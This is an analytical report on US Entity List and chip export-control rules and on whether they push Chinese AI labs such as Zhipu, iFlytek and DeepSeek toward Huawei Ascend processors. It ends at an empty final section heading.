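# Whether putting Chinese AI labs on the US Entity List pushes them toward Huawei Ascend and other Chinese chips

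## What an Entity List designation cuts off

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send items covered by US export rules without a licence. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models. Critics argue that such restrictions drive Chinese AI labs to Chinese processors, above all Huawei's, and so help build up a rival to Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Whether they are right depends first on how much a listing legally takes away from a lab that could not buy the best American chips anyway.

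AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Labs use them for training, which computes a model's parameters and can occupy thousands of linked chips for weeks. They also use them for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users' requests and requires fewer chips. Programmers have written most AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so a lab that switches to another make of chip has to adapt its code as well as buy new machines. Huawei's Ascend processors are the best known of the domestic chips, meaning those that Chinese companies design.

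### The Zhipu rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Entity List, but a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on it. The committee needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It adds a name by majority vote but removes or changes one only by unanimous vote, according to the bureau's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). A single department can therefore keep a lab on the list indefinitely.

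The rule on Zhipu was published in the Federal Register (2025) on 16 January 2025 and took effect the same day. It names ten Zhipu entities: the parent, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, five more companies in Beijing, and one each in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The committee's one-sentence explanation was that these companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The rule contains no evidence for this, and Zhipu called the decision baseless.

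All ten entries carry the same terms. Exporters need a licence for every item "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, which cover US-made items and some foreign-made ones that depend on US technology. Applications face a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally be refused. These restrictions cover far more items than the country-wide chip controls, which apply to every buyer in China but only to a narrow band of powerful processors and the machines that contain them. For example, an exporter needs a licence to sell Zhipu an ordinary American server part that an unlisted Chinese company could buy without one.

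Some commentary overstates how harsh the listing is. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a newsletter post on the decision, reported that Zhipu had also received a "Footnote 4" designation. Under section 734.9(e)(2) of the regulations, that designation extends US rules to additional foreign-made goods when the listed company is a party to the deal. Zhipu's entries in the Federal Register have no footnote and cite only section 744.11. So if US rules don't cover a foreign-made part when it is sold to other Chinese buyers, they don't cover it when it is sold to Zhipu either. Nvidia's chips are still restricted, because the country-wide controls have their own foreign-product rule, which covers advanced chips made in Taiwan.

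A listing does not automatically cover a company's affiliates. A September 2025 rule would have applied the restrictions to them, but the government suspended it that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, the restrictions do not apply to affiliates that are not themselves listed, but a supplier who knows that the goods will go on to a listed company still needs a licence.

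### Which Nvidia chips any Chinese lab could buy

The country-wide controls began in October 2022. They required a licence to export a chip to China if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links and nearly the same computing power, and any unlisted Chinese lab could buy them. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test and barred these chips as well. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, needed no licence. It had about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but faster memory, which suits inference.

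That was the situation when the committee listed Zhipu. For the next three months, an unlisted competitor could order H20s freely but Zhipu could not. Then, in April 2025, the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20, and sales to all of China stopped. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that about three months later the administration reversed course and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. Officials would now grant licences, but H20 sales to China still required them, and Zhipu remained at a disadvantage.

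On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the US government. A legal analysis on JD Supra traces this arrangement through to a rule issued the following month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of the H200. The rule sets that level partly by a ceiling of 21,000 on "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, while Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds the ceiling and still faces a presumption of denial. Exporters must also show that shipments of a product to China will not exceed half of its US shipments, and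 an independent American laboratory must test the chips.

US officials approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to congressional records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals came within six months. Tencent and its subsidiaries received permission for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some recipients were added only after their approval. That list is separate from the Entity List, and evidently a company could be on it and still get chips.

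But US approval has not reliably led to deliveries. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far. The first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H20 and H200. But by mid-November it was no longer shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the halt as the company's own choice and adds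 that China had already been refusing most deliveries.

In late 2026, a Chinese lab that is not on the Entity List may seek a licence for an H200 but cannot get a new H200 from Nvidia. It has almost no chance of a licence for any newer chip.

### What the listing adds

The extra burden on a listed lab differs a good deal from one item to the next.

| Item | Unlisted Chinese lab, December 2026 | What a listing adds |
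|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell and later chips | Presumption of denial | Nothing of substance |
| H200-class chips from Nvidia or AMD | Case-by-case licences; Nvidia has stopped shipping | Presumption of denial, and no use of them through a licensed buyer's cloud |
| Ordinary servers, processors and network equipment subject to the EAR | Mostly no licence | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
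| Unpublished software and technical data subject to the EAR | Mostly no licence | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Chips the lab lawfully owns | May keep and run them | Licence needed for American spare parts |
| Computing rented abroad | Data centre needs a licence above a set volume | No separate ban |

The second row covers a listing's greatest effect on AI chips. Under the January 2026 policy, an exporter must certify that no end-user control prohibits the sale, and the Entity List is such a control. The buyer must also screen its remote customers and exclude any that the end-user rules prohibit. If Tencent received licensed H200s, it could use them for its own models but could not rent them to Zhipu. An unlisted start-up might be able to rent them, provided it was named among the remote users that applicants must disclose.

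The effect on software is less clear. The regulations generally don't restrict software that a company publishes for anyone to download, and Nvidia offers much of CUDA that way. A listed lab probably loses more access to Nvidia's confidential code and engineering help than to CUDA itself. Its existing CUDA programs keep running on its existing chips.

A listing is also narrower than a financial sanction. An American company may still sign a contract with a listed lab or pay it for a service, as long as the deal doesn't transfer any item subject to the EAR. Suppliers may well stop dealing with listed labs anyway, because checking each transaction costs money and a mistake can bring penalties.

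### Rented computing

For most of this period, the largest gap in the restrictions was cloud computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau held in a January 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export under its regulations. A Chinese lab could therefore train a model in Malaysia, for example, on Nvidia chips that no one could lawfully have shipped to Beijing. On this reading, a listing made little difference to cloud access because the lab received a service and no goods. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens thinks this training may have happened in data centres outside China.

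Even then, guidance of May 2025 warned that a supplier could need a licence to provide chips to a cloud provider if it knew that the provider would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance did not restrict ordinary commercial training. The House passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill to bring remote access under export controls (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*), but the administration acted first.

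The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance at one data centre or across several linked ones. Dividing by the H200's score gives roughly 760 chips, a number useful for experiments and inference but small for pre-training a leading model. The rule also covers data centres that take on such customers after buying their chips. Centres that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems,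 such as those run by online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

The new control applies according to where a company is headquartered, so it covers both Zhipu and unlisted labs. Officials will review applications case by case, and a customer's listing would presumably count against it. Still, the rule narrows the gap between listed and unlisted labs. Both could rent computing power abroad at scale before November, but now they can do so only if the data centre has a licence.

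### The warning about Ascend chips

Huawei's chips are the obvious replacement if American ones are out of reach, but on paper US law restricts those too. On 13 May 2025 the bureau issued guidance on the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains that Huawei's chips very probably depend on US technology, software or machinery at some point in their design or production, which makes them subject to the EAR and means that somebody needed a licence. The bureau presumes that nobody obtained one. Under General Prohibition 10, anyone of any nationality who then knowingly buys, sells, finances, services or even uses such a chip commits a further violation. The same presumption may apply to other advanced chips from Chinese companies. A company can try to rebut it, though the law firm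 expects that to be hard in practice.

The guidance probably does not deter a lab that runs Ascend chips inside China and sells little abroad. It could matter to a lab that still buys American equipment or wants foreign customers, because the bureau may respond by putting a foreign company on the Entity List. Zhipu is already on the list, so the threat of being listed has lost most of its force for that company. A listing might therefore push a lab towards Huawei by removing a reason for caution, as well as by cutting off its American suppliers. This is an inference from the rules, and it would need evidence from a lab's conduct to count for much.

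### The test

The critics are right only if a listed lab moves further or faster to domestic chips than it would have done unlisted. Training its next model on Ascend chips would not be enough to show this, because the country-wide controls also deprived its unlisted competitors of Nvidia's best products, and Beijing turned away many of the chips that Washington was willing to license.

Because Zhipu was listed in January 2025, the available comparisons are its own use of domestic chips before that date and unlisted labs' use of them afterwards. One of those labs is DeepSeek, whose listing the government had reportedly approved by June 2026 but not carried out. The comparison with unlisted labs is most informative for periods when the law treated the two groups differently. In the first months of 2025, only unlisted labs could buy the H20 freely, and from mid-2025 to November 2026, only they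 had a realistic chance of a licence. Between April and July 2025, nobody in China could lawfully buy an H20, so a move to Huawei in those months is weak evidence of the Entity List's effect.

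## What Zhipu did after it was listed

On 15 January 2025, the day before the listing took effect, Zhipu said that it had its own core technology for large models and that being listed would "not materially affect" its business. In the full statement, which Geopolitechs reprinted, Zhipu described its models and products but did not mention chips. The statement is weak evidence, because any company in Zhipu's position would want to reassure customers. Zhipu's spending and choice of hardware before and after the listing are more informative.

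### What Zhipu told investors

When Zhipu offered shares to the public in Hong Kong at the end of December 2025, it had to describe its place on the Entity List to investors who could hold it liable for errors. It said it had not relied on any item subject to the EAR between the start of 2022 and June 2025. Its directors expected no material harm as long as Washington did not widen the rules or list more of Zhipu's companies.

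The claim about EAR items is hard to believe if taken literally. In mid-2022, researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu trained GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter language model, on 96 Nvidia servers with eight A100 chips each. The most likely explanation is that time rented on someone else's Nvidia chips did not then legally count as an "item". Zhipu rented on a very large scale, and its computing fees soon made up most of its research budget.

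| Period | Computing fees within R&D (RMB million) | Share of R&D spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15 | 17% |
| 2023 | 312 | 59% |
| 2024 | 1,553 | 71% |
| First half of 2024 | 603 | 70% |
| First half of 2025 | 1,145 | 72% |

This growth continued after the listing. In the following six months, Zhipu spent 90% more on computing services for research than in the same months of 2024. But it bought less equipment. Capital expenditure fell from RMB462 million in 2024 to RMB75 million in 2025, while research spending rose by 45%, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology, the name under which Zhipu's shares trade.

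That is roughly what one would expect if the listing made servers harder to buy but did not affect rented computing. However, Zhipu had been moving towards renting since 2023 and might have continued to do so without the listing. None of these figures separates Nvidia chips from domestic ones.

Almost a year after it was added to the Entity List, Zhipu warned investors that a bill in Congress to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology through the cloud could harm its business. This suggests that Zhipu still depended partly on rented American chips, since a lab that rented only Chinese chips would have little to fear from such a law. But this is weak evidence, because lawyers include even remote risks in these disclosures.

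The listing also did not cover one of Zhipu's two principal subsidiaries, a Tianjin company with registered capital of RMB950 million. None of the ten listed entities is a Tianjin company. While the affiliates rule remains suspended, that subsidiary can buy for its own use on the same terms as any unlisted Chinese company.

The best-documented effect on Zhipu of being put on the Entity List was financial. Because of that status, US rules on investment in Chinese technology barred Americans from buying shares in its public offering. They could buy shares only once public trading began.

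### Huawei chips before the listing

Zhipu had trained a language model on Huawei's chips about two and a half years before the committee listed the company. The model, CodeGeeX, writes computer code and has 13 billion parameters. In a 2023 paper, Qinkai Zheng and colleagues from Tsinghua, Zhipu and Huawei describe training it on 1,536 Ascend 910 processors with MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for building and training models. The run lasted about two months and ended in June 2022, before even the country-wide controls began. It overlapped with the training of GLM-130B on Nvidia's chips.

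CodeGeeX was a small model by later standards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. CodeGeeX processed 850 billion tokens, so training it took about 6.6 × 10²² operations. GLM-5, the leading model that Zhipu released in February 2026, needed about a hundred times as many. The 2022 run therefore shows that the partnership with Huawei, the engineers' experience and some of the adapted code existed before the listing, but not that Zhipu could have trained a leading 2026 model on Ascend chips.

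Zhipu had a commercial reason to continue that work. Installing models on customers' own machines brought in 84% of its revenue in 2024 and 74% in 2025. Its customers include public bodies, which Beijing has pressed to buy domestic hardware. To win their business, a supplier needs models that run on Ascend, whatever chips it uses in its own research. By June 2025 Zhipu was telling investors that its models worked with more than 40 chip platforms and that it could change computing suppliers without serious technical trouble.

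After the listing, Zhipu announced that its models could run on Chinese chips, which fits this pattern. Verdict reports that Zhipu, by then calling itself Z.ai internationally, adapted its GLM models to Huawei's Ascend server chips and to the Kirin chips in Huawei's phones and laptops. In September 2025 it released GLM-4.6 with support for chips from two other Chinese designers, Cambricon and Moore Threads. These announcements concern inference. Adapting a finished model to a new chip takes work, but it is a much smaller commitment than training the next model on that chip.

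### GLM-Image

On 14 January 2026, almost a year after the listing took effect, Zhipu released GLM-Image, a model that generates images from text. Zhipu says it did everything from data preparation to large-scale training on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers, which contain Ascend chips, using the MindSpore framework. This is the clearest case of Zhipu training a model on Ascend after its listing.

GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters in two main parts. A 9-billion-parameter model first generates a sequence of tokens that sets the image's content and layout, much as a language model generates text. A 7-billion-parameter part then turns those tokens into a detailed image. The design is good at rendering legible text in images. On CVTG-2K, a test of rendering several pieces of text in one image, Zhipu reported that about 91% of the words came out correctly, the best result among open models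 at the time. Zhipu claimed only that the model's general image quality matched that of mainstream competitors.

Even so, GLM-Image is weak evidence that Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's for training a leading language model. GLM-5 has more than 40 times as many parameters. Training a model that large requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and slow links, failed chips and immature software cause the most problems at that scale. An image model can also be good enough to sell without being among the world's best at reasoning or programming.

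The claim that Zhipu trained GLM-Image entirely on Huawei hardware is also uncertain because Zhipu initialised the 9-billion-parameter part from GLM-4-9B-0414, a language model it had published in April 2025. It has not said which chips it used to train that earlier model. The Ascend servers may have done all the training specific to GLM-Image, but much of the model's knowledge of language may have come from an earlier run on other hardware.

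### GLM-5 and its undisclosed training chips

Zhipu trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, on 28.5 trillion tokens. The model uses about 40 billion of its parameters for each token. The technical report describes at length how Zhipu adapted the finished model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Ascend, Cambricon and Moore Threads, but it does not name the chips used for training. If it did, GLM-5 would be much better evidence on whether the listing pushed Zhipu toward Chinese chips.

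Zhipu's engineers began adapting GLM-5 to Huawei's Ascend chips by reducing the memory it needs. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 1.5 terabytes, too much for a single Huawei Atlas 800T A3 server. The engineers stored most of the parameters in 4 bits so that it would fit on one. They also wrote new low-level code that combines several steps of the calculation, so that the chips spend less time moving data. They reported that one Chinese server then performed about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters", but that description is too vague for an outsider to check the claim.

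Knowledge Atlas Technology went further in its annual results, claiming that its models now run on domestic chips with inference efficiency comparable to that of top international chips. It attributed this to designing software and hardware together, with custom code to hide delays from memory access and communication between chips. But it did not name either set of chips or give a speed or a cost per token. "Efficiency" could mean output per chip, per watt or per yuan, and a cheap, slow chip might do well per yuan. The claim is plausible for a model that engineers have tuned carefully to one machine, and it covers only inference.

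Several news sites reported in February 2026 that Zhipu had trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore. Reuters reported only that Zhipu had used domestic chips for inference. The other sites may have confused GLM-5 with GLM-Image, a 16-billion-parameter image model that Zhipu had released a month earlier and said it had trained entirely on Ascend. Zhipu made no such claim about GLM-5, though it would have had every reason to advertise the same achievement for its flagship. This suggests that it used at least some Nvidia chips, but it might also have kept quiet to spare a supplier unwelcome attention.

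The business review in Zhipu's annual results describes the company's training methods in some detail but doesn't name the chips used to train either GLM-5-Turbo, which Zhipu built for software agents, or the model it succeeded. The review mentions maximising "GPU utilization" during post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. Huawei calls its own processors NPUs, but people in the industry use "GPU" loosely, so the term is only weak evidence that Zhipu used another company's chips.

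The results also give a reason for the interest in domestic chips that has nothing to do with the Entity List. Zhipu told shareholders that demand for computing had exceeded supply since February 2026, when the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent program, sharply increased use of its models. It raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% that month, and by March access to its models through its platform cost 83% more than at the end of 2025. It responded to the shortage by investing more in "Day 0" adaptation, which means having a new model ready for domestic chips on the day of its release. Any lab with more demand than it could meet would do the same if it could get the chips. The listing may well have worsened Zhipu's shortage by closing off H200 licences, but unlisted Chinese labs were short of computing too.

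### iFlytek's four-year delay

One other listed Chinese developer has trained large language models on Huawei hardware. The Commerce Department put iFlytek, a speech-recognition company based in Hefei, on the Entity List in October 2019, citing the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In October 2023 iFlytek and Huawei unveiled Feixing-1, a large computing cluster built from Ascend chips. In January 2024, more than four years after the listing, iFlytek released Spark 3.5, which it said it had trained on that cluster.

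The long delay doesn't rule out the listing as a cause. Huawei had launched the Ascend 910 only in August 2019, and iFlytek didn't yet need thousands of chips for a large language model. iFlytek released its first Spark model in May 2023, after ChatGPT had set off a race among Chinese companies.

iFlytek's case fits the critics' account better than anything Zhipu has done. The largest Chinese companies not on the Entity List ordered billions of dollars' worth of A800 and H800 chips while they were still allowed to buy them. iFlytek could not buy the chips on the same terms, and it became the first prominent Chinese developer to commit its main language model to Huawei.

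The comparison is still imperfect. Reuters reported that Baidu, which was not on the list, ordered 1,600 Ascend 910B chips in August 2023, apparently because it expected tighter American controls. The order was modest for a company of Baidu's size, but it shows that an unlisted firm could also turn to Huawei in the same months. iFlytek also stood to gain from an all-Chinese system even if Nvidia had been willing to supply it, because its largest shareholder is the state-owned China Mobile and it sells to schools, hospitals and courts.

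### How much the order of events supports

Zhipu worked with Huawei on CodeGeeX before it was listed, so the listing didn't start that work. It may still have made Zhipu use Ascend for more of its training than it otherwise would have. Testing this would require knowing which chips Zhipu used for its main models in 2023 and 2024, which Zhipu hasn't published. If it went back to Nvidia after CodeGeeX and returned to Huawei only in 2025, the listing would look much more important.

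The timing of GLM-Image also gives the critics little support. Zhipu built it on a model published in April 2025, so the training on Ascend servers probably happened after all H20 sales stopped that month. By the time sales could resume, Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. An unlisted lab planning an image model in those months would have had much the same reasons to try Huawei.

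The fall in Zhipu's equipment purchases is better evidence that the listing had some effect, since it came in the first year of the new licence requirement. But as far as the accounts show, Zhipu replaced those purchases with rented computing, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that ran on Huawei's chips.

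## DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips without a listing

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose low-cost R1 model set off a fall in American technology shares in January 2025, is the best available comparison for Zhipu. Both companies train large language models that anyone can download, and both face the country-wide chip controls. But DeepSeek is not on the Entity List, so its use of Huawei's chips gives some idea of what Zhipu might have done without a listing.

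The interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department never published the decision, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (June 2026). A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain restricted American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Listings for more than 100 other companies were also pending. People familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

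The department has since resumed adding companies to the Entity List, but apparently not DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes a 25 November rule that added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because they might divert advanced chips.

### The first deployment and the failed training run

DeepSeek's models were running on Ascend chips within days of R1's release. According to a book on Ascend by Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University, cited in Eastmoney's news report *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), Huawei's leaders decided on 28 January 2025 that its cloud business should support DeepSeek quickly. Over the next two days, during the Lunar New Year holiday, the two companies set up and tested more than 3,000 Ascend chips in a Huawei data centre to run DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek could still lawfully order Nvidia's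 H20 at the time. Huawei seems to have acted because R1 had suddenly become very popular and Huawei wanted the traffic.

Training on Huawei's Ascend chips went much worse. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend after R1's release, and that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on the chips. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but even with their help DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with slower connections between chips and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei for inference. These problems delayed the model, which DeepSeek had meant to release in May.

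These weaknesses hurt training more than inference, because chips training a model together must exchange results at every step, while a server answering users can fail without stopping the others.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also reported the delay. It added that Western hardware still generated most of DeepSeek's output in September 2025, so even for inference, DeepSeek had only partly moved to Huawei chips.

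The failed run matters for the critics' argument because DeepSeek was willing to switch and had help from Huawei's engineers, so the obstacle was the chips. A listing would have given DeepSeek a stronger motive to train on Ascend, but it would not have made the chips more reliable. DeepSeek had planned to release the model in May, so it had probably begun the attempt by early spring, while it could still buy H20s.

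### Pressure from Beijing

The officials who encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend were part of a wider campaign. At the end of July 2025, just after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Bloomberg reported in August that the authorities had told companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres could use only domestic chips.

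DeepSeek was probably more exposed to this pressure than most start-ups. R1 had made it a national symbol, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting of business leaders with Xi Jinping in February 2025.

Beijing's campaign applied to listed and unlisted companies alike, so it is a separate cause from any American listing. It is still connected to American policy, since years of export controls had given Chinese leaders good reason to want their own supply of chips. But those controls were country-wide, and Chinese leaders would have had that reason even if Zhipu had never been listed.

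### What UE8M0 does

On 21 August 2025, a week after the Financial Times story, DeepSeek released V3.1 and said the model used a format called UE8M0, meant for Chinese chips soon to be released. Shares in Chinese chip companies jumped, although DeepSeek had not named a chipmaker.

The format is part of a method for saving memory. FP8 is a family of 8-bit number formats, which chips can move and multiply faster than the more common 16-bit ones. The most common version, E4M3, has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction, and can represent numbers up to 448. Many values in a model fall outside the range E4M3 handles well, so software groups the values into blocks and gives each block a scale. It divides each number by its block's scale before storing it, then multiplies by the scale to recover it.

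UE8M0 encodes that shared scale, not the numbers themselves. The name stands for "unsigned, eight exponent bits, no fraction bits". A stored value E represents a scale of 2^(E−127), so a scale can be 1, 2 or 4 but not 3.

If the largest value in a block is 1,000, the exact scale would be 1,000 ÷ 448, or about 2.23, which UE8M0 cannot represent. A scale of 2 would turn 1,000 into 500, which is too big for E4M3, so the software rounds the scale up to 4 and stores it as 129, because 2^(129−127) = 4. Dividing 1,000 by 4 gives 250, which is rounded to 256 because E4M3 can represent only multiples of 16 in that range. When the chip multiplies 256 by 4, it gets 1,024 instead of 1,000, an error of 2.4%.

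The exact scale would have returned 1,000 perfectly, but only because it was chosen to fit that value. A value of 900 in the same block would come back as about 929 with the exact scale and as 896 with the power of two. With either scale, most of the error comes from E4M3's three fraction bits. Rounding the scale up loses some range at the bottom, so very small numbers in the block are more likely to become zero.

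In return, the hardware can be simpler. Multiplying a binary floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so the chip can add two small integers instead of doing the full multiplication that an arbitrary scale would need. The scale also takes one byte, compared with four for an ordinary 32-bit scale.

The main Ascend chips on sale in August 2025, the 910B and 910C, could not benefit because they do not support FP8 arithmetic in hardware. The 950 series, which Huawei announced the following month, is the first Ascend generation that does. In *Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor*, Peddie lists FP8 and MXFP8 among the formats that the 950DT supports. In MXFP8, blocks of FP8 numbers share a power-of-two scale.

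But Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and other companies published the format in 2023 as part of an open standard, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips also support it in hardware. V3.1 is good evidence that DeepSeek was preparing for Chinese chips in the summer of 2025, but using the format did not commit DeepSeek to them, since it also made the model easier to run on Nvidia's newest products.

### From V3.2 to V5

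DeepSeek's later steps towards Huawei differ in how much they required of the chips and how well public evidence supports them. In the table, "done" means a service is running or the code is public, "announced" means a participant has described the work, and "reported" means journalists have attributed it to unnamed sources.

| Date | Step | Kind of work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | V3.2-Exp runs on Ascend and other Chinese chips at launch | Inference | Done |
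| April 2026 | V4 runs on Huawei's Ascend supernodes | Inference | Done |
| June 2026 | A team including Huawei refines V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips | Post-training | Announced |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek publishes Ascend versions of its low-level software | Inference, with parts useful for training | Done |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek publishes the code that serves V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950 | Inference | Done |
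| 2027 | DeepSeek trains V5 on the Ascend 950 | Pre-training | Reported plan |

Chipmakers did much of the early work of getting DeepSeek's models to run on Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware reported that when DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, Huawei's software team published instructions for running it on Ascend, and two other Chinese designers, Cambricon and Hygon, announced support for their own chips. Any chipmaker can do this with a model that is free to download, so support at launch is, by itself, weak evidence of which chips the developer prefers.

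V4 tied DeepSeek's business more closely to Huawei. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei had adapted all its supernodes (large groups of tightly linked chips) to run the model, and had worked with DeepSeek before the release. It also reported that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. DeepSeek told customers that a shortage of high-end computing limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle. According to Eastmoney, DeepSeek expected to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes shipped in volume in the second half of 2026. TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) reports that by June V4 was already running on the 950 and Huawei had moved its cloud deployment of the 950DT forward to August.

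China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* claims that DeepSeek built V4 for Huawei's chip from the start. This claim is third-hand, because the newsletter relies on a Chinese article about a paywalled SemiAnalysis study. DeepSeek may also be helping to shape Huawei's future chips, according to *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026).

The post-training run in June was a bigger technical test than inference. Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen updated all 1.6 trillion of V4-Pro's parameters on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to a Shenzhen government post described in Feng (2026), *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. The post did not name DeepSeek, and the team would not have needed DeepSeek's help, because V4-Pro is free to download. The run is therefore evidence of what Ascend chips can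 do, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek chose to use them. It also left out pre-training, which takes far more computing.

The software DeepSeek released on 30 September is better evidence of its own intentions. It included Ascend versions of the company's code for multiplying matrices, for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) and for moving data between chips. Eastmoney notes that each of these matches a tool DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia's chips. Huawei opened up some of its chips' low-level instructions to make this possible. The release also extended the programming language TileLang to Ascend, so programmers can use it to write for both makes of chip. That weakens one of Nvidia's main advantages, the difficulty of moving code away from CUDA.

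Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the release as a trade. Huawei lacks a leading lab to prove its chips, and DeepSeek, which has leading models, "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027, citing pressure from outside and inside China.

On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the system that runs its commercial service. In a two-hour sample from Ascend 950 machines, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens of input, and V4.1 Flash typically began its answer in 277 milliseconds, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Most of that input was cached from earlier requests, so the delay would be longer for new text. Chu (2026) reports in the state-run Global Times article *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek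 open-sources inference code* that DeepSeek estimates each chip card brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. These figures show that DeepSeek now earns money from Ascend at scale, but the estimate is of revenue, not profit, and doesn't show whether an Nvidia chip would do the job more cheaply.

DeepSeek has not given up on Nvidia. DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which DeepSeek cannot realistically import. The company may want foreign developers to use its software, or it may have access to Blackwell chips somewhere.

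Training V5 on Huawei chips would be DeepSeek's largest step toward Huawei. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the report to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet that cited several people in the industry. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) adds the planned date and chip model. The 950DT has much faster links between chips than the 910C, which addresses one of the problems blamed for DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips in 2025. DeepSeek had to go back to Nvidia after that attempt, so the V5 plan should be given little weight until the model exists.

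### What this implies about a listing

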